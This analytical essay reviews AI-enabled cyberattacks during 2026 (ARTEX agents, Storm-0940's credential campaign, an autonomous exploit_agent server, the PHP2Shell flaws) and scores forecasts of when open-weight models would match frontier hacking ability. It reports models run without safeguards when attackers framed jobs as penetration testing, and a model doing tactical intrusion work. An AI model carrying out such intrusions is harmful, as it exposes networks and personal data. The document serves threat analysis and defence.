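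Booz Allen's own tests are more useful for interpreting such reports. The company had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic corporate network and judged them by the network's logs. Only one could carry out a complete attack, but 17 of the 18 broke in without human help. By the summer of 2026, then, almost any leading model could break into a network.

### ARTEX

The attacks with the most official evidence used ARTEX, a free tool that a Chinese engineer published in July 2026 for authorized security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, as the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains. In that alert, dated 13 November, the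 FBI traces malicious use back to at least August.

Storm-0940, a hacking group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government, ran the largest known campaign. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group compromised ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software, and abused application credentials, the keys that programs use to log in to one another. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group had been breaching governments, defence companies and banks since September. In several cases it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, but Microsoft found that most of the attempts failed.

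An attack that relies on credentials doesn't require Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits. Storm-0940's advantage seems to have been the volume of its sign-in attempts. Microsoft reported 2,900 attempts per minute, aimed at more than 2,250 tenants (separate customers' cloud accounts), according to Kapko (2026), *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*.

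That figure also makes the harm easy to overstate. The FBI first wrote in its alert that the ConnectWise compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. In the version published six days later in the Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers had only attempted to sign in to them. Anyone using the first wording would have counted thousands of failed or unconfirmed attempts as breaches.

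The FBI says criminals also used ARTEX in a series of financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. According to the FBI, the tool lets people with very little technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once. Their use of it meets part of the definition of broad access, because these criminals had no state backing and the safeguards didn't stop them.

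The models they had access to were probably well below the Mythos level, however. Some ARTEX consoles under attackers' control showed which models they used. According to the FBI, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated because it was capable enough, cheap, and had no visible safeguards when the user presented the job as penetration testing. Even DeepSeek's more expensive V4-Pro had fallen well short of the Mythos level in AISI's July tests. By November attackers could have downloaded GLM-5.3, but most of those whose consoles investigators could examine were using cheaper models.

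### Exploits with nobody at the keyboard

Google's threat analysts have commented on automated attacks several times during the window. Because these statements come from one team over several months, they are a better guide to change than unrelated incidents, although the team would also find more attacks if it looked harder.

In April, Google had not yet widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*. In September, it described attackers who had used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*. It still had not seen a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. On 16 November, Google announced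 in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

The new evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held a system called exploit_agent, connected to several frontier models and to other models running locally. According to Markovic, the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and runs it. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data about the victims pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

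Otto describes this as an attack run by AI from end to end, but the Google statement that he and Markovic both quote covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without a person involved. Somebody still built the system and presumably chose its targets. The FBI's December notice described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), while ThreatRoundup notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs.

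Of all the cases, exploit_agent comes closest to requiring new ability, because it used the same method GLM-5.3 used to break Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. But exploit_agent targeted web applications, which are usually much easier to break than browsers. The server also held password-guessing scripts, which could account for some of the stolen data on it. Nobody can tell whether a model from early 2026 could have written the working exploits without knowing which model did write them.

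| Case | Who observed it, and how | Model | Did it need Mythos-level ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organizations, September 2025 | Anthropic, from its own service | Claude | No, it came seven months too early |
| Criminal zero-day, reported May 2026 | Google, from traces in the code | Unknown | Probably not |
| 50 applications in ten hours, late summer 2026 | Unit 42, investigating for a customer | Unknown | Nothing suggests so |
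| Governments in an Asian country, August 2026 | Booz Allen, second-hand | Unknown | Too little detail |
| Storm-0940, from September 2026 | Microsoft, investigating the attacks | Unknown, run through ARTEX | Probably not, as it relied on credentials |
| South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | FBI, citing earlier reports | Unknown, run through ARTEX | Nothing suggests so |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Google, from an exposed server | Several, frontier and local | Possibly for some exploits |

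The criminal zero-day probably didn't come from a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool, which is far simpler than taking over a browser. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about five weeks before Google's report, and no comparable open-weight model existed.

None of these attacks clearly required Mythos-level ability. Markovic quotes Google's assessment that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched systems, but faster and against more targets.

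### Black October

In the second half of October, software maintainers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling it Black October. The best known were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, together called PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to run code on a server remotely. The developer Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, cites an estimate that they affected more than 70% of the internet. Another flaw from those weeks was in GitLab, a system many companies use to store their source code. It had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected releases going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

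Defenders at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, separately found the two PHP flaws behind PHP2Shell using frontier models. Calif was working for OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme. An audit had reported one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers hadn't fixed it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. Two years later, people with better models worked out how. PHP2Shell is therefore good evidence that AI has made building exploits easier, at least for defenders with access to leading models.

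Attackers learned of the flaws through a leak. The maintainers had planned to publish the fix on 22 October. They moved it up to 21 October after the leak, but attackers were already using the flaws by then. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for showing a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early.

A hint can be enough to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer who used his own AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a different GitLab flaw in September, one day after its disclosure. These cases show attackers exploiting the patch gap very quickly, but not finding such flaws for themselves, which a restricted model would have helped them do in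 April.

Many of the people who rushed to exploit PHP2Shell had poor tools, or little skill with good ones. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them non-working and probably AI-generated. If criminals had been routinely using Mythos-level models, more of the exploits should have worked. This is only weak evidence that they weren't using them, because people who publish exploits often want attention, while a criminal with a working exploit has good reason to keep it private.

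The damage is hard to add up because counts of breaches leave out the cost of attacks that narrowly failed and of sites going offline as a precaution, which costs money even if nobody attacks them. For example, the volunteers behind Alpine Linux rebuilt their GitLab server after someone tried to exploit it, and discovered that upgrading GitLab had not fixed the flaw in Ruby, the language GitLab is written in, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

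### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview with open weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after its release. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He wrote that people who warned of unprecedented harm from open models had in effect made a testable prediction, and that it looked likely to fail. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats this argument and reconsiders it.

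Lambert was responding to warnings about Mythos. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" because attackers would have zero-days for essentially all software. Lambert found Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable.

By 30 October he still largely stood by what he had written, but he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He thought the chaos had so far been confined to companies running large digital products. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step towards harm, since an attacker who can break Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

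One reply is that he looked too early. Criminals need time to adopt a model, and the public needs time to hear about it. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 would cause serious harm. If such harm had only a 20% chance of becoming visible by early October, then seeing none should have lowered that estimate to just 44%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

If the chance of seeing it had been 80%, the same lack of reports would have lowered the estimate to 17%. The 20% and 80% are invented, but the delays in known cases suggest that 20% is more realistic for early October. Anthropic's espionage case took about two months to become public. The FBI issued its alert about three months after the first known malicious use of ARTEX, and Microsoft published its account of Storm-0940 three to seven weeks after the breaches began.

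A second reply is that early patching prevented some of the harm. Lambert inferred what would have happened in April from what happened after August, but defenders had almost five months of restricted access in between. If Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software that still contained the flaws defenders fixed during those months. GLM-5.3's quiet first month is therefore weak evidence of what would have followed.

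In one case, defenders may have prevented the damage directly. The criminals behind the zero-day reported in May planned to use it on a large scale, and Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered them, so it isn't clear how much the discovery helped.

Prevention can't fully explain the lack of harm, since open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of Glasswing's findings. The lack of harm also doesn't show that defenders prevented it, because there may have been little danger to begin with. Researchers could test these two explanations by comparing software that defenders searched early with similar software that they didn't. If early patching mattered, attackers should have exploited fewer zero-days after August in the software that was searched early.

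The ARTEX evidence partly supports Lambert. Attackers were doing well enough with cheap models, stolen credentials and old flaws, so a lack of capability may not have held most of them back. A free copy of Mythos Preview might have changed little for those groups. But the same evidence weakens his use of GLM-5.3 as a test case. If few attackers were using it, the calm after its release shows mainly that they had not adopted it, not how much harm they could do with it.

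### From download to routine use

The adoption lag is the time between a model becoming available to download and criminals using it routinely. During that time somebody has to host the model at a price criminals will pay, connect it to tools, and learn which jobs it does reliably. Criminals also need a reason to switch from methods that already make money. Outsiders then see the result only after a further delay:

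first public sign = release + adoption lag + time to detect and disclose

If attackers take two months to adopt a new model (an assumption) and disclosure takes another three weeks to three months, as in the known cases, the first public reports of attacks with GLM-5.3 would appear between late November 2026 and the end of January 2027. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, they would appear between late January and early April 2027. The absence of such reports in early December is therefore only slightly reassuring.

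Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its July release, which shows how fast the first adopters can be. Greig (2026) writes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but that copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles between June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count is a better measure of the tool's spread than of the number of attackers.

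The next lag could be shorter, because the tools already exist. Someone who runs ARTEX with a DeepSeek Flash model can switch to a stronger one by changing a setting. The main remaining obstacle is price, and the attackers' preference for Flash suggests that they care about it. Attackers may therefore start using Mythos-level ability routinely when a model as cheap as Flash reaches that level, which could be some time after the first open-weight model does. GLM-5.3 Flash might already be such a model, if it performed as well against Chrome as Anthropic reportedly found.

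Exposed consoles are the most promising source of data. Researchers could record every month which model each attacker-controlled console uses, and measure how long after release a new model reaches, say, 10% of them. Investigators have already checked which models some consoles use, but a single snapshot can't show how quickly attackers adopt new ones. The sample would miss careful attackers, so researchers would need to check it against seized servers and the abuse records of companies that host open-weight models.

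Decoy systems could help show what attackers' agents can do. A researcher could set up a server whose defences only a Mythos-level model has broken in tests, and record when someone first gets through. Skilled people would sometimes get through too, but an attack that adapts within seconds and runs without pausing is probably automated.

Incident responders could supply the missing denominator. For each case, they would need to record when the intrusion began, when someone discovered it, whether the attacker used a previously unknown flaw and, if they could tell, which model was involved. According to ThreatRoundup, CISA has already responded to AI-driven incidents at federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure organizations. The agency could publish monthly totals without naming victims.

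## How the estimates have fared

By 9 December 2026, nobody had documented attackers routinely using Mythos-level ability, but open-weight models with close to that ability had been available for weeks or months. This is enough evidence to convert the estimates into dates and check most of them against what happened.

### Three end points and a few rules

The scores use three end points. The first is an open-weight model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. The best date for that is the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The second is an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks. The date for that is 4 November, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The third is routine use of such abilities by attackers, which hadn't happened as far as outsiders could tell.

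The August date is the less secure of the two. If a full match is required, the date is November at the earliest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights, and Moonshot AI promotes the model for coding, 3D modelling and financial research in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, but those networks are a poor test of exploit building.

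An estimate given as a range is right if the event falls inside it, and one given as a single date is right if the event falls close to it. "Within six months" is a deadline, so it is right if the event comes before then. An estimate is early if its last date passes before the event, and late if the event comes before its first date. Every estimate gets two weeks' leeway at each end, because people who speak in months seldom have a particular day in mind.

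### The scores

An asterisk marks the end points closest to the event each forecaster described. Three rows have no asterisk because Stamos's forecast was about finding bugs, Palo Alto Networks' April forecast was about such models becoming commonplace, and Anthropic's June forecast was about "many" other companies having them.

| Estimate | Dates | Exploit building (end of August) | Network attacks (4 November) | Routine use (not yet seen) |
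|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos, 7 April | About 7 October | Late by 6 weeks | Early by 4 weeks | Early |
| Clark, 13 April | April to October 2027 | Late by 33 weeks* | Late by 23 weeks* | Open |
| Palo Alto Networks, 17 April | By 17 October | Right | Early by under 3 weeks | Early |
| Sacks, 1 May | About 1 November | Late by 9 weeks | Right* | Early |
| Amodei, 5 May | 5 November to 5 May 2027 | Late by 10 weeks* | Right* | Open |
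| Palo Alto Networks, 13 May | 13 August to 13 October | Right | Early by 3 weeks | Early* |
| Flare, 22 May | 22 November to November 2027 | Late by 12 weeks* | Late by under 3 weeks* | Open |
| Anthropic, 2 June | 2 December to 2 June 2027 | Late by 14 weeks | Late by 4 weeks | Open |
| Tang, June | By 31 December | Right* | Right* | Open |
| Clinton, 24 June | 24 January to 24 April 2027 | Late by 21 weeks* | Late by 12 weeks* | Open |
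| ThreatDown, July | By January 2027 | Right | Right | Open* |
| AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, from 7 April | 7 August to 7 November | Right* | Right* | Early |

In the cells with asterisks, every forecast of a model's arrival was either right or too late. Only Palo Alto Networks' date for attackers' use has passed, and it was too early. So forecasters tended to underestimate the developers of open-weight models, and the one case we have suggests that they overestimated how quickly attackers would follow.

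Clark's estimate was the longest, and the first part of it also overestimated the time. He expected other companies to have similar systems in a few months, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 ten days after he spoke. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated corporate attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

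Clinton's estimate of seven to 10 months is more accurate if he meant a lag counted from 7 April. On that reading, it was right for network attacks and ten weeks too late for exploits.

Flare's separate estimate for criminals on a budget looks even more cautious. It expected affordable end-to-end attacks between May and November 2027. More than six months before that range begins, Kimi K3.1 Pro was completing attacks on a small simulated network for about $42 each. But Flare never gave the price it thought criminals would accept, so this result doesn't quite show that the estimate was wrong.

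Many of these scores depend on the scoring rules. With a month's grace instead of two weeks, five of the seven misses in the network column would become hits, while the exploit column would stay the same. If GLM-5.3 didn't count as a match and the exploit date moved to November, Palo Alto Networks would lose both its hits in the exploit column, and Amodei and Sacks would gain one each.

### Estimates that nobody can score

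Some warnings are too vague to check because they would fit almost any outcome. Examples are Anthropic's "not long", the Five Eyes leaders' "months", and Palo Alto Networks' statement on 7 May that its timeline had sped up.

Other estimates give a number but don't clearly define the event. The table counts Palo Alto Networks' forecast of three to five months as early, because AI-driven exploits were not the norm by mid-October. But the forecast could also be counted as right, because it said only that they would "start" becoming the norm. It was also right if the event was attackers gaining access, as Axios reported it, or attacks of unprecedented speed, as Cybersecurity Dive did. The company's own researchers judged in late summer that events were proving them right, but forecasters who choose what a forecast meant afterwards will usually conclude that it was correct.

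The way a news outlet reports an estimate can also change whether it scores as correct. Clark's estimate was months too late as Washington Technology reported it, but correct as Semafor reported it, because Semafor left out the lower bound.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's June forecast came true, because that depends on what counts as "many". By December, at least three companies (OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot) had models near or above the Mythos level on some test.

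### How a right answer can be luck

A wide range is more likely to contain the actual date. Someone in April who knew nothing about the subject might have thought an open-weight match equally likely at any time in the next 24 months. They would have given a three-month range, like the one based on AISI's lag, a one-in-eight chance of containing the date, a six-month range a one-in-four chance, and "within a year and a half" a three-in-four chance. Flare's range was a year wide and still missed both dates, which counts against it more than missing by the same few weeks would count against a narrow range.

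When enough people guess, somebody will be right. If twelve people each picked a three-month range at random and independently, at least one of them would hit the date about 80% of the time:

1 − (7/8)¹² = 0.80

The forecasters had reasons for their estimates, and several had good information. But we should expect a few of a dozen estimates to be right even if none of the forecasters had good information.

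The dozen estimates also amount to very few tests, because two companies' release dates decide both columns. A company could delay a release for commercial or political reasons that have nothing to do with the forecasters' skill. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for ten more weeks, Palo Alto Networks' two hits on exploits would have been misses, and Amodei's and Sacks's misses would have been hits.

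The threshold also moved, since AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, the April version. If an earlier open-weight model had already equalled Mythos Preview on networks, the true date is before 4 November, and the estimates that count as early in that column were more accurate than they appear. Epoch AI wrote in August that open-weight models did not yet have the relevant level of ability, but it was comparing them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the Mythos models.

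Finally, all the forecasts were about what would follow a single jump in capability. Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on cyber tests, and followers reached its level in roughly their usual time. They may take longer after the next jump, particularly if its source is harder to copy.

### A forecast that someone could score

A scorable forecast names the model to beat, the test and who runs it, a date, and a probability. In July, after CAISI had published Mythos Preview's score, a forecaster could have written: "There is a 70% chance that by 31 October 2026 someone will have published the weights of a model whose developer or CAISI reports at least 57.2% on ExploitBench." (The 70% is invented.)

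The Brier score is the usual way to mark such a forecast. If p is the probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

A score of zero is perfect, one is the worst possible, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The best candidate by 31 October was GLM-5.3, for which Z.ai reported 54.4%. That was below the threshold, so the event didn't happen and the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, which is poor. If the forecaster had set the threshold three points lower, at 54%, the event would have happened and the score would be (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is good. The score therefore depends heavily on a small difference on one benchmark, and two official tests of GLM-5.2 differed by almost three points. A forecaster could reduce this problem by making several forecasts at different thresholds and averaging the scores.

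Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person says 100% to sound confident, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. A vendor who gives no probability avoids this penalty.

Two markets on the forecasting site Manifold show the difference that wording makes. One, *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available*, lists Mythos Preview's scores on five coding tests and requires a public model to match at least three of them. Traders spread their probabilities over the months, with 32% on June and 14% on November or later. Anyone can check the answer, but it concerns coding, not hacking.

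Traders in Manifold's market *Stephen Casper*, named after an AI safety researcher, put a 90% chance on a system with cyber capabilities comparable to Mythos being widely available by the end of 2026. Expert consensus decides what counts as "comparable", and access through a paid service counts as wide availability even if the developer blocks harmful requests. GPT-5.5 might have met these criteria within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, so the 90% is weak evidence about when attackers would benefit.

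Strict wording has a drawback too, because it can exclude relevant events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. Their median forecast was a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June, and the US issued its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days later. The institute decided that the order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. That was correct under the rules, but most people who worry about such restrictions would have wanted to count it.

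The newest official forecast could almost be scored. Martin quotes the NCSC's view that today's closed frontier is "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". That gives a date and a likelihood. If it also named a test, such as completing AISI's Zero Energy network, the forecast could be scored in January 2028 without dispute.

### What British officials expected in 2024 and 2025

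The NCSC was forecasting how AI would affect hacking well before Mythos Preview. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, dated 24 January 2024, covered the next two years, and a second assessment in May 2025 covered the period to 2027. Both use the government scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

| Assessment | Judgement | Stated likelihood | Outcome by December 2026 |
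|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Right; the first well-documented case was in September 2025 |
| January 2024 | Sophisticated use stays with groups that have good training data, expertise and money | Highly likely | Partly wrong; attackers used models that others had trained |
| May 2025 | Finding flaws and building exploits is the most significant AI development in cyber | Highly likely | Right |
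| May 2025 | The time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation falls further | Almost certain | Right; IAPS put it at 20 hours in April 2026 |
| May 2025 | More state and non-state groups get AI tools for breaking in | Highly likely | Right |
| May 2025 | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Right so far |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Disputed |

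The record is good, though some of the judgements were easy. Exploitation had been getting faster for years, so it was safe to call further acceleration "almost certain".

The NCSC's 2024 assessment was weakest on what would hold attackers back. The NCSC expected training data to be crucial, and thought that only a few states might own enough malware to train a model that could evade security filters. It expected AI to give even highly capable states only minimal help in moving through a network after breaking in, and to give novices none. Twenty months later, Claude did most of the tactical work for the attackers in the espionage case Anthropic reported, though it was a commercial model that they had not trained. The NCSC had overlooked how much a general-purpose model could do for people who only rented it. It did assume no significant breakthrough in AI, and said that one could matter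 a great deal for exploit development.

The last row of the table matters most for the defenders' window. When the NCSC made that judgement, AI models had only just begun to solve expert-level hacking tasks. UK AISI reports that no model could complete one before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later. It could also take over a small simulated network by itself.

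Whether the forecast was wrong depends on the meaning of "development" and "advanced". If "development" includes what AI laboratories build and test, the forecast had failed by April 2026, at least for weakly defended networks. If it means attacks by criminals or states, the closest case is exploit_agent, which found and exploited flaws in web applications without human involvement, but such attacks may not be "advanced". Taking 30% as the middle of "unlikely", the Brier score is 0.49 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes the year 2027. If it does, the second reading stays open for another year.

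The NCSC added, "Technical surprise is likely." I think that was the most useful sentence in the assessment and also the hardest to score, because the NCSC didn't specify which of its other judgements the surprise would overturn.

### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

The platform questions with known outcomes are about AI hacking ability in general, not open-weight models, but their results still show how well forecasters judge the pace of progress in this field.

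Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and they were more inclined than most people to expect fast progress. One of the things they predicted was the best score by the end of the year on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score was 35% when they answered, their median forecast was 62%, and the actual result was 82%.

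The forecasters did much better on other subjects. They forecast 40% on a test of very hard mathematics, where the result was 40.7%, and slightly overestimated a well-known coding test. Cybench was their largest miss among the five benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss, based on the few dozen people who explained their answers. Some thought the tasks sounded hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. The second mistake was sensible and may recur, because developers of dangerous models do have reasons to keep quiet.

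Small groups on the forecasting site Metaculus came closer. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, eight forecasters gave an early estimate of 70.3% on the same Cybench question, which was also too low. The latest estimate in Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* is 82.6%, almost exactly the result. The early estimate is the fairer test, because forecasters can update as new scores come out, and an estimate made near the deadline mostly reflects whether they have read the news.

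Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cyber risk from low to medium by the end of 2025, which it did. The survey's median forecast was 60%, for a Brier score of 0.16. The Metaculus forecast, from eight people, was 85%, for a score of 0.02, and the 90% forecast in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* scored 0.01. One question isn't enough to show that the smaller groups were better forecasters, since someone who always answers 90% would have done just as well on it.

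Questions about harm are harder to settle. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. It drew 67 forecasters and stayed open until its deadline, so probably no attack had met its criteria before then. To count, an attack had to use AI, cause significant disruption, and be publicly attributed to a state, all within about six months. Investigators often take longer than that to attribute an attack, so even a firm "no" would be weak evidence that no such attack took place.

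The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected victims to report $25 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2026 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. If they kept growing at the average rate since 2022, they would reach about $26.6 billion in 2026, so the slow-progress forecast is below the trend. The FBI's 2026 total won't be enough to score either forecast properly, because each is conditional on AI progress up to 2030. The experts also thought deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages, would be a main cause of the losses, so a large rise could come from fraud rather than exploits.

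### Extrapolation against judgement

AISI's lag is the only estimate in the scoring table that was right on both models and also had a first date that could have proved wrong. This is not enough to show that extending past lags beats expert opinion, because AISI published the lag only in July. A fair comparison would use what an analyst could have extrapolated in April.

| Lag used | Dates, from 7 April | Exploit building | Network attacks |
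|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 1.1 to 5.3 months, October 2025 | 10 May to mid-September | Right | Early by 7 weeks |
| AISI's 6 to 10 months for 2025 | 7 October to 7 February | Late by 6 weeks | Right |
| Citizen Hacker's 106 days | About 22 July | Early by 5 weeks | Early by 15 weeks |
| AISI's 4 to 7 months, July 2026 | 7 August to 7 November | Right | Right |
| The same, plus 7 months for the jump | March to June 2027 | Late by 27 weeks | Late by 18 weeks |

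AISI had measured the 2025 lag in internal tests, so outsiders in April didn't have it. Epoch AI's figure was public but described general ability. An analyst would have had to use judgement to choose a lag.

The best example of an extrapolation published at the time comes from Citizen Hacker, a website that tracks how fast downloadable models catch up. Its *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* found that the delay on a coding test had fallen from 440 days to 106. It gave an 85% chance that downloadable models would match Mythos Preview in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity by 31 December 2026. *The Metric*, on the same site, sets the thresholds at 94.5% on a test of graduate-level science, 77.8% on a coding test, and 83.1% on CyberGym.

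This forecast is easier to score than anything the vendors or laboratories published because it names its tests, a date and a probability. GLM-5.3 passed the CyberGym threshold in August with 84.5%. The other two thresholds must also be met for the forecast to come true, and its deadline is still three weeks away.

The 85% estimate is less well supported than its precision suggests. It comes from fitting a curve to five or six leading scores and resampling them 1,000 times, which can't add information to those few points. Citizen Hacker then multiplied the probabilities for the three abilities as if they were independent, while also arguing that better reasoning leads to better coding and hacking. If each ability had a 95% chance, multiplying would give about 86%, but the true figure could be as high as 95% if the three rise together. The headline estimate is also for downloadable models,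 whereas the curve follows the best unrestricted models, including closed ones on general sale, which arrive sooner.

The choice of test matters more than any of this, because a forecast can be precise and correct but about the wrong ability. In April, the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym, already ahead of the best closed models on general sale (Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%). GLM-5.3 later passed Mythos Preview on CyberGym but was still behind it at building exploits.

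Even so, extrapolation was fairly accurate. The simple lags in the table missed by at most 15 weeks, while Clark missed by 23 to 33 and Clinton, as interpreted in the scoring table, by 12 to 21. Cybench is further evidence for extrapolation, since forecasters there were wrong partly because they didn't extend the trend. But those are only two cases, and some guesses did just as well. Stamos and Sacks estimated about six months without showing how they got there, and neither missed a model's arrival by more than nine weeks.

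Flare also used past lags but did worse than either of them. It set its first date six months from the day of writing, which was six weeks after Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April. Counting from the announcement would have given 7 October, in time for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The adjustment for the jump was reasonable, but it turned out to be wrong and caused the most error. People at Anthropic may have reasoned similarly, since they had seen how large the jump was and all of their dated estimates put open or rival models later than AISI's lag implied.

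None of this helps estimate attackers' use, because there is no past series to extend. The nearest available measure is a count of attacks. *Attackers Will Go After What Companies Already Trust, ZeroFox's 2027 Forecast Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company ZeroFox counted about 718 ransomware and extortion incidents a month in 2026 up to October, a 25% rise from 573 a month in 2025. The count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, or show which ones needed a Mythos-level model. Unlike most vendors who warned about Mythos, ZeroFox gives a probability for each of its 2027 scenarios.
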